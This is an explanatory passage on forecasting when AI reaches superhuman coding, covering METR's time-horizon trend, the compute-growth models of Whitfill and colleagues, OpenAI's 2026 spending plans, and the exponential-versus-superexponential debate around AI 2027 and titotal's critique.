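| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
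| Codebases of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and number of agents | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These figures are medians in months, and they add up to about 43 for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation draws each gap from a wide range and then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

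The evidence for most rows is thin. For the gap in feedback, Jurkovic found lags of 7 and 15 months before agents did as well on METR's messier tasks as they had on its cleaner ones. FutureSearch noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score at least 25 times an hour, versus 3.4 for human experts, and might struggle without a score to check. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains FutureSearch's longer estimates. Its forecasters expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year rather than fiftyfold, and thought communication between agents was the most likely unforeseen difficulty.

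In April 2025, this method gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for SC, 16 months later than his horizon method. He trusted it more because it models the gaps explicitly. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such lists have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI crosses the old ones. Someone in the same discussion replied that people did once make this mistake about chess, but that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. The row for anything not on the list is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, but nobody has data to estimate it.

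A forecaster can convert the gaps into a longer target horizon, which helps explain why some proposed targets are so large. In the running example, the horizon reaches one work-month in April 2028. Lifland's gaps, excluding those for speed and numbers, add 17.6 months, or 4.4 doublings, which is equivalent to a target of about 1.8 work-years. FutureSearch's add 48.4 months, or 12.1 doublings, which is equivalent to about 370 work-years. These conversions assume that the 2024 pace corresponds to a four-month doubling time, and they ignore any speed-up from AI. A forecaster who has already raised the target horizon to allow for messy company work would count the same difficulties twice by also adding these gaps.

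## Turning growth in compute into growth in time horizon

The target dates so far assume that the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, regardless of the supply of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues concluded that if the growth rate of a company's research and development (R&D) compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. In the running example, halving compute growth from May 2026 onwards lengthens the doubling time from four months to eight, so the horizon reaches one work-year in about July 2032 instead of June 2029.

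Halving the growth rate of compute here means halving the number of doublings per year. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year doubles it twice a year, so at half that rate its compute would double once a year.

### From compute to time horizon

The derivation begins with the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is software efficiency, C is training compute, and F is a smooth function whose shape they leave open at first. If g stands for growth in doublings per year, it follows that:

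g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the number of times the horizon doubles when effective compute doubles once.

Software efficiency needs an equation of its own. Whitfill and colleagues take one from the economics of innovation, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to:

E^λ / A^β

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiment compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, software progress would gradually slow down, because A would keep rising. Growing experiment compute offsets this. Progress settles at a steady rate once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when:

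g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total R&D compute. Both therefore grow at the same rate as the total, g_R, which gives:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data that the company's R&D compute also grew at a roughly steady rate from 2018 to 2025. Converting spending to FLOP required some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how busy they were. If g_Y and g_R were both constant, γ must have been constant as well, so each doubling of effective compute multiplied the horizon by the same factor. Horizon growth is then a fixed multiple of compute growth, and that multiple is close to 1 because the two grew at almost the same rate in the OpenAI data.

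Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one causes the other. The claim that slower compute growth would slow the horizon therefore comes from the model's assumptions:

- **Experiment compute is the only input to software progress.** The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI.
- **Training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute.**
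- **Software progress adjusts quickly when compute growth changes.** Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months, and they ignore the delay between obtaining chips and releasing a model.
- **γ stays the same after 2025,** at amounts of compute that nobody has yet used.

The assumption about labour matters most. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no labour term, so a million extra AI researchers would add nothing to progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. They say the model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until a software-only singularity begins. METR's simpler model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the bottleneck is people doing the tasks AI can't yet do.

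### A test on two model families

If γ is constant, models that differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of horizon against compute with logarithmic scales. Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are unsuitable for testing this because companies change their methods from one to the next. Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

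They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For the Llama models they ran METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. This produced 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They then fitted lines with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within these groups (R² = 0.906).

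The points flatten at the top because the largest models gained less from additional compute than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models METR has measured. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. The fit improved to an R² of 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as long.

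The slope is consistent with the trend in OpenAI's data. Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Multiplying the slope of 0.454 by 1 + 0.95 gives 0.89 horizon doublings per doubling of R&D compute, close to the ratio of about 1 in the historical data.

Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate software progress. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed rise in horizons, then subtracted the growth in training compute. The remainder implies that software efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to earlier estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

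The test supports only one part of the model, that γ is roughly constant. It doesn't show whether experiment compute drives software progress, because each family holds the software fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

The faster trend since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or two doublings a year. A horizon that doubles every four months has three doublings a year, which makes 1.5 horizon doublings per compute doubling instead of about 1. With a slope of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow almost a hundredfold a year to match that pace. If training compute grew fourfold a year, software efficiency would have to grow 24-fold.

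Either software progress became much faster or γ is higher for recent frontier models than for Llama and Qwen. A forecaster who combines a four-month doubling time with the proportional rule assumes that the newer, higher ratio will last. If the ratio fell back to 1 while compute still grew fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to six months, and the time horizon in the running example would reach 2,000 hours in January 2031.

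### Labour and the split between training and experiments

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation for software progress. They give labour about two thirds of the weight and experiment compute one third, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding labour makes only a small difference because training compute, which contributes directly to effective compute, still slows. If hiring slowed along with compute, as it might if the same investors pay for both, the cut would be 50% again. In the running example, a 45% cut instead of 50% moves the date from July 2032 to January 2032.

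By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI agents might add labour at that rate if they could do the work of researchers. The appendix therefore makes little difference to a forecast if only humans do the research, but could make a large difference if AI does much of it. This assumes that labour can make up for missing compute, which may not hold if researchers already spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

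Companies could also change how they divide compute between training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues show that their rule still holds if the two grow at different rates, provided each one's share of compute already matches its contribution to effective compute. They call this balance plausible. But elsewhere in the paper they assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute, while a balanced split at λ/β = 0.95 would be close to half and half. With such a small training share, the rule depends on the split staying fixed.

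Suppose a company's R&D compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, and the company raises the share for training from 10% to 25%. Training compute then grows fivefold, while experiment compute grows by two thirds. By the paper's equations, horizon growth falls by about 23% that year instead of 50%. The company can't repeat this for long, and giving experiments a smaller share will slow its software progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share, even if growth in their total compute slowed. A slowdown in compute growth might therefore take a few years to affect the horizon fully.

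### The delays under OpenAI's 2025 plan

To show the effect of slower compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

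If compute growth slows, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the trend. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts lower and still has further to rise when compute growth slows.

The running example shows the same effect. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until January 2028, when it reaches about 99 hours, and every eight months after that. It reaches one work-month in July 2028, only three months later than it would have without the slowdown, and one work-year in November 2030, 17 months later. Forecasters therefore need to think much harder about the supply of compute for distant targets than for near ones.

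Whitfill and colleagues also tried a concave version, in which γ falls as compute grows. It fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though a more flexible curve usually fits at least slightly better. Under this version, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven, because each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. They conclude that their main results are a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish. If doublings get easier instead, the main results are an upper bound.

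The paper's forecast dates are already outdated. At the pace of METR's November 2026 results, the horizon would pass one work-month around the middle of 2027, about two years before the paper's trend date and six years before its slowdown date. The forecast started from too slow a trend, so agents may reach some of the paper's milestones before any slowdown begins. These results don't test the rule, because growth in OpenAI's compute has not yet slowed.

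### Why compute growth might slow down

Whether a slowdown will happen depends partly on lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once while the returns are uncertain. They will pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. But larger expansions take longer to build:

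| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

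Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen.

Some projects move much faster. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. It also accepts that lead times could increase by half as much as it estimates. Electricity may be harder to speed up. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which covers the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook, reports that building a renewable power plant takes one to five years and that work on transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

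So far, OpenAI has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI also forecast that its data centres would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

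The size of the whole industry may limit how fast OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the rest of the industry only until they use most of the world's compute. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

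Growth in global compute may be slowing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold historically, and projects 1.25-fold by 2031 because of shortages in chip production, mainly of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If a leading company's R&D compute grew only 1.25-fold a year, the doubling time in the running example would lengthen from 4 months to 25 under the proportional rule.

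### Whether the plans of 2026 change the forecast

OpenAI has greatly raised its compute spending plans since the forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used, which The Information's headline described as a "$350 billion computing cost problem". In February, OpenAI expected to spend around $600 billion through 2030 (The Business Times, 2026). The figure rose to about $750 billion in July (Quartz, 2026) and about $856 billion by September (CNA, 2026). Stan (2026) traces the $856 billion figure to an investor presentation from July.

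A larger spending total doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown, because horizon growth depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much a company has. The table shows the growth rate implied by each 2026 plan. The calculation assumes that each total covers 2026 to 2030, that OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, and that spending then rises by the same percentage every year, including after 2030. It also assumes that compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical figure. In the running example, the time horizon doubles every four months until January 2027, and its growth then slows in proportion to how far compute growth falls below its past rate of fourfold a year.

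| Plan | Total through 2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Example reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 45% | 1.9-fold | May 2032 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | 57% | 2.0-fold | October 2031 |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | 65% | 2.1-fold | June 2031 |

The increases since February bring the date forward by 11 months. The newer plans exceed the 2025 plan in dollars but, like that plan, imply that compute growth will slow. Even under the largest plan, compute would grow at only a little more than half its past rate, measured in doublings per year.

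The dates also depend on when OpenAI spends the money. If its spending rose 2.5-fold in 2027, in line with its forecast for data-centre capacity, it could grow only about 33% a year from 2028 to 2030 without the total exceeding $856 billion. If that slower growth continues past 2030, the date moves to January 2032, seven months later than with steady growth, even though the total is the same. Yearly figures are therefore useful to a forecaster, especially those for the last years of the plan.

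These totals include compute for serving users. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's costs for running its models increased fourfold in 2025. If serving users takes a growing share of compute, R&D compute will grow more slowly than the table suggests. OpenAI may also fail to raise the money. CNA reports that it expects $840 billion of revenue through 2030, slightly less than it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. But OpenAI raised its estimate by more than 40% between February and September, so another increase would not be surprising.

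### How the AI Futures Model uses the trend

In the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) would need, and then simulates when a company will have that much. It doesn't assume that horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth.

The calibration first simulates past progress, with humans doing all the research, to estimate effective compute at each date. The model then matches these estimates to the time-horizon trend, which gives a curve of time horizon against effective compute instead of date. Extending the curve to the horizon the forecaster has chosen for AC gives the effective compute requirement. The forecaster can add a further gap if reaching that horizon on benchmark tasks would not be enough to replace a company's coders.

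The running example again assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, threefold from training compute and fourfold from software efficiency. At 0.84 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute, the 9.3 horizon doublings to 2,000 hours take 11.2 doublings of effective compute. AC therefore needs about 2,300 times the effective compute of May 2026. A company reaches that level in June 2029, the same date that the straight line gives.

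The requirement depends on the estimate of past software progress, which is very uncertain. An error in that estimate would not change the date if training compute and software efficiency kept growing at their past rates. If software efficiency had really been improving eightfold a year, the requirement would rise to about 20,000 times the effective compute of May 2026, but effective compute would also be growing 24-fold a year, so the date would still be June 2029. The error would matter if those growth rates changed. If training compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year while software progress continued unchanged, the date would be September 2030 with fourfold software progress and about May 2030 with eightfold.

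The larger disagreement with Whitfill and colleagues is over how much software progress slows when compute growth slows. Their model assumes that both slow in the same proportion. Under that assumption, if growth in both training and experiment compute slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the running example would reach 2,000 hours in October 2034, about four years later than if software progress continued at its old pace. The AI Futures Model falls between these two assumptions. In it, slower growth in experiment compute holds back software progress, but human researchers, AI coders and better research taste also contribute to that progress. AI Futures Project says that software accounts for most of the progress in most of its simulations.

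Compute still has a large effect on its dates. When the group replaced its AI 2027 model, its median-parameter date for the superhuman coder became about five years later. The group attributes about one year of this change to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another year to including experiment compute as an input to software progress.

Separating the requirement from the date also lets a forecaster change one without changing the other. New evidence about chip supply affects only how quickly effective compute grows. The requirement changes if the forecaster chooses a different target horizon or expects later doublings to need less additional compute than earlier ones.

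## Choosing between an exponential and a superexponential trend

Every doubling of the horizon in the running example has so far taken four months. If each future doubling is faster than the last, the horizon will take less time to reach one work-year and will eventually become infinite. Choosing an exponential or a superexponential curve can change a forecast by many years, and forecasters have little data to guide the choice.

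### What is accelerating

On a chart of horizon against calendar date, growth is superexponential whenever each doubling takes fewer months than the one before. This could happen just because companies buy chips faster. If effective compute in the running example grew 24-fold a year instead of 12-fold, the doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.1, even though each doubling still needed the same proportional increase in effective compute.

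AI Futures Project uses "superexponential" more narrowly, to mean that each doubling of the horizon needs less added effective compute than the last. Growth of this kind doesn't always show when the horizon is plotted against calendar time. For example, if the first doubling took four months, and each later one needed 10% less added effective compute while effective compute also grew 10% more slowly, every doubling would still take four months.

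AI systems that help with research can also accelerate the trend by making effective compute grow faster. Hybrid models calculate this effect separately. A forecaster who fits a superexponential curve to calendar dates and then adds a research speed-up may therefore count the same acceleration twice.

### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The first n doublings then take:

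T(n) = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

In the running example, D is 4 and n is 9.3. If r is 0.9, rⁿ is about 0.37, which gives the 25 months mentioned earlier for doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite time:

T(∞) = D / (1 − r)

With these numbers that is 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, three months after the exponential trend reaches one work-year.

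The table gives the number of months after May 2026 at which the example reaches each horizon.

| r | One work-month | One work-year | Ten work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (doublings lengthen) | 26 | 46 | 68 | Never |
| 1 (exponential) | 23 | 37 | 51 | Never |
| 0.95 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 19 | 27 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 25 | 29 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

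The choice of target affects the forecast less as r falls. Raising the target from one work-year to ten adds 13 months to the exponential forecast, but only four months when r is 0.9. An r just below 1 differs little from the exponential in practice. With r at 0.99, the time horizon in the example reaches one work-year in 36 months and becomes infinite after 33 years.

The AI Futures Model applies the same series to effective compute instead of months, with the doubling-difficulty factor, d, as the ratio. If the next doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the one after requires dτ, and the one after that d²τ. A d of 1 gives an exponential in effective compute, and a d above 1 makes each doubling harder than the last.

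In the running example, τ is 0.36, a 2.3-fold rise in effective compute. With d at 0.9, a one-year horizon needs about 180 times the effective compute of May 2026, compared with 2,300 times on the exponential trend. An infinite horizon needs about 4,000 times the May 2026 level.

The dates still depend on the supply of compute. If effective compute grew sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, the horizon would reach one work-year in April 2029, ten months later than at the faster rate. The same slowdown delays the exponential forecast by 15 months.

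### The argument from infinite horizons

The main argument for a superexponential trend comes from Kwa and colleagues, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also discusses it. An AI that could reliably do every task that expert humans can would have an infinite horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

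An infinite horizon is possible only if task length means how long people take. Some critics instead treat task length as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, and on that view any AI would find some tasks too hard. An infinite horizon in METR's sense is a weaker claim, because it covers only tasks that people can do.

The choice of trend also depends on how much time and compute the AI gets. AI Futures Project scales both with the human effort a task takes, so longer tasks get larger budgets. If an AI plans and corrects its mistakes better than people do, its success rate might rise with task length, or it might fall but level off above 80%. Either way, the 80% horizon would be infinite. AI Futures Project considers these outcomes substantially more likely than a success rate that eventually drops below 80% on extremely long tasks, though it doesn't rule that out.

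Lifland tests the idea by imagining a company's own coders working 100 times faster. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If the attempts were independent and the coders could recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt would be enough for an overall success rate above 80%. At a million times the speed, a chance of less than two in a million per attempt would be enough. But attempts by the same person are not independent, because someone who lacks an idea the task requires may fail every time. Someone who can't recognise a good result also gains little from trying again.

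Even if the argument is right about where the curve ends up, it doesn't show when the curve bends. The horizon could grow exponentially up to ten work-years before it shoots upwards, and then a forecaster with a target of one work-year should use the exponential. AI Futures Project accepts that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, but thinks such an abrupt change is less likely than a gradual one. In the project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo adds that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump should be uncertain about its date, so the probability that it has already happened should rise fairly smoothly over time.

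### The argument from shared skills

The other argument develops Lifland's intuition that very long tasks require few new skills. Someone doing a months-long project divides it into parts, attempts one, and then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. Much of the skill lies in planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, which are useful in many projects and many times within each. Very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and knowing one fact rarely helps with a task that needs another. Doubling the time horizon should therefore take less added effective compute at long horizons than at short ones.

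To quantify this, Lifland first estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, then calculated the d that his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. If weeks are counted in working hours, the longer jump then needs about two thirds as much added effective compute as the shorter one. Comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years implied a d of about 0.7, so the longer jump would need only about an eighth as much.

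A single value of d can't match both estimates. Lifland tried other functions but found none that fitted better and was about as simple, so he kept a constant d with a median of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 partly because it fitted past data poorly. He acknowledges that the curve he chose accelerates too strongly at short horizons relative to long ones.

If the running example instead used 0.93 for the first six doublings, up to about 200 hours, and 0.7 after that, the horizon would still reach one work-year in about 25 months, but it would become infinite only two months later. The forecaster's assumptions about very long tasks would therefore hardly affect the date for a one-work-year target, but they would determine the date for a much longer one.

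These numbers come from one person's experience of coding. Lifland calls them weak evidence, but he gives them some weight because there is so little other evidence about d. Later doublings could plausibly be harder instead if each increase in task length requires a lot of new training on tasks of that length, since there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects.

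### How AI 2027 extended the horizon

The AI 2027 horizon-extension method started in 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland told AXRP that for this method he gave 45% weight to a superexponential trend, 45% to an exponential one and 10% to a subexponential one, in which doublings get harder. He thought the trend should probably be superexponential, but so many people disagreed that he weighted the two main options equally. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, a figure he said seemed roughly reasonable.

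Each simulation extended its curve to the horizon that the forecaster had chosen for the superhuman coder (SC), then added time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. The total was in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation then converted it to calendar time, assuming that AI's help with research would make progress faster than in 2024.

The choice of target matters much less under a superexponential trend. Before accounting for any research speed-up, the exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's target of 1.5 work-months after 45 months and Lifland's target of ten work-years after 73 months, a gap of 28 months. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months.

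According to AI Futures Project, the method predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one, using median parameters and including the research speed-up.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the method, which objected in part to the curve itself. The formula for the time until the horizon becomes infinite, D / (1 − r), doesn't include the starting horizon or the target. With AI 2027's values, it gives 45 months whether today's AI can do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

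AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. In the running example with r at 0.9, an AI with half the starting horizon would first need one extra doubling. That doubling would take 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 months, so the AI would reach an infinite horizon in 44 months instead of 40.

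This answers the objection when the AI really is less capable, but not when a forecaster is correcting METR's scale. For example, converting the starting horizon to the working speed of experienced staff lowers the start but leaves the observed doubling time at four months. The conversion delays the forecast date of a one-year horizon by 9 to 17 months on an exponential trend, but by only 3 to 5 months on a superexponential trend with r = 0.9. A forecaster who uses the superexponential trend is therefore assuming that large errors in measuring today's horizon have little effect on the forecast date.

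titotal also found the reasons for the curve inadequate. The original write-up had argued that the trend would look more superexponential if it allowed for the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it really is, which is a reason to expect slower growth. The authors removed the argument. They also agreed that the rest of their case was underdeveloped, and later set out the arguments from infinite horizons and shared skills in more detail. titotal had doubted both, noting that the original write-up did not fully endorse the first and that long tasks offer AI less material to learn from.

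Another objection was that the model fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI assistance in 2022 had made research slower than having no AI at all. AI Futures Project traced this to a bug in how the code estimated the research speed-up between 2025 and SC. At the halfway point, it used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this alone delayed the median date for SC by nine months. With the fix, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The authors say the good fit was largely luck, because they had not tested it before publishing.

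The curve in the best-known graph from AI 2027 did not come from the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. Two AI 2027 authors had also presented new AI results as consistent with the curve. AI Futures Project agreed that it should have used a real model run or labelled the graph more clearly. It later also found a bug that had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. It maintains that the graph understated its case, because the curve was above the model's central path for 2025 and the new results would have looked even more impressive against the model.

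titotal's most general point was that many curves fit the same data. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's points almost equally well. By 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then sketched six stories about AI progress, each of which fitted if the forecaster was allowed a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. Their dates for superhuman coding ranged from within a year to never. AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

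titotal argued that 11 data points can't support a model with many parameters, and that people should not base life decisions on such a model. AI Futures Project replied that without one, forecasters would adjust for the same factors by intuition, and others would have less chance to check those adjustments. titotal has the stronger argument about how much the data can establish. But leaving d out of a model doesn't avoid the problem, since an exponential forecast assumes that d is exactly 1.

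The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems the two critics raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for SC in the horizon-extension model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland's May 2025 revision had already made the rate of shrinkage uncertain instead of fixing it at 10%. It also let some simulations start with an exponential trend that became superexponential later. titotal found this delayed change arbitrary. Lifland included it because he considered the argument from shared skills much stronger for horizons of years than for horizons of days.

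The authors moved further from titotal on the central disagreement. Lifland told AXRP that in the newer model he gives about 90% weight to a superexponential trend, double his original figure. The 90% is less extreme than it sounds because it includes values of d so close to 1 that they barely change the forecast.

### How far one parameter moves the date

Thomas Kwa found that changing the doubling-difficulty factor alone could move the AI Futures Model's forecast date for the automated coder (AC) from 2028 to about 2050. Few other choices in the forecast change the date as much, and this one is based mostly on intuition.

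The effect of this choice depends on the other settings. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, would delay AC by five years, to 2034. If he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030, according to AI Futures Project. However, he doubted that his other settings should stay the same.

A superexponential trend that starts slowly can reach a given horizon on the same date as an exponential trend that starts faster. Suppose the first doubling in the running example took 5.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach one work-year in 34 months, as it would on an exponential trend with a doubling time of 3.7 months. After that the forecasts diverge, and the superexponential horizon becomes infinite 55 months from the start.

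A forecaster should choose the doubling time and the growth curve together. Starting from the recent four-month doubling time and adding superexponential growth assumes that the recent speed-up will last and that growth will accelerate further. Kokotajlo suspected that much of the speed-up came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. If so, the forecast should start from a longer doubling time, whether the curve is exponential or superexponential.

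### What data could tell the curves apart

The most direct test is to wait and see whether doubling times get shorter. The table shows how long this might take in the running example.

| Date | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 8.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| May 2027 | 25 hours | 32 hours |
| November 2027 | 70 hours | 158 hours |
| May 2028 | 198 hours | 1,290 hours |

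After a year the two curves differ by a factor of 1.3, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 13. Results from several models would narrow the uncertainty, but probably not enough to tell the curves apart clearly before late 2027. By May 2028 the gap is large, but the superexponential trend is then only a month from the one-year target, so a forecaster who waits for clear evidence would get little warning.

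The doubling time reported for METR's November 2026 update is 3.6 months, which is how long the second doubling would take in the example with r at 0.9. But that is only 10% shorter than 4 months, and METR's January estimate for models released since 2023 had an uncertainty of about 20% either way. The reported figure therefore doesn't settle whether the trend is exponential or superexponential.

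Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were growing exponentially or superexponentially. METR's new tasks have postponed that problem.

Researchers can also look at how success varies with task length. Lifland expects the fitted curve to flatten before the horizon becomes infinite, as agents improve most on the longest tasks. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. Researchers can check this with published figures, because a flatter curve increases the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. That ratio hardly changed from 2019 to early 2025.

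Plotting horizons against effective compute would remove the effect of faster spending. Whitfill and colleagues did something close to this with the Llama and Qwen models and found a roughly straight line, though a curve that bent downwards fitted slightly better. This is evidence against superexponential growth at short horizons, but it barely tests Lifland's view, because he expects substantial acceleration only at horizons of weeks to months, which those models could not reach.

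Other benchmarks can also help distinguish the two trends. AI Futures Project expects Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If horizon doublings are getting easier, each additional point on the index should multiply the horizon by a larger factor than the point before. If the index and the horizon speed up together, faster growth in effective compute is the more likely explanation. In December 2025, Kokotajlo observed that other benchmarks had sped up along with METR's, and he took this as a reason to doubt that the horizon trend had already become superexponential.

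## Judging whether reinforcement-learning compute can sustain the trend

The time horizon has doubled roughly every four months in recent years, compared with every seven months over the longer record. A rapid increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute could explain the difference without superexponential growth. AI companies started with so little RL compute that they could increase it much faster than their total training compute, but only until it became a large share of that total. Extending the four-month doubling time to 2029 assumes that something else will sustain the trend once RL compute growth slows.

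### How RL could have sped up the trend

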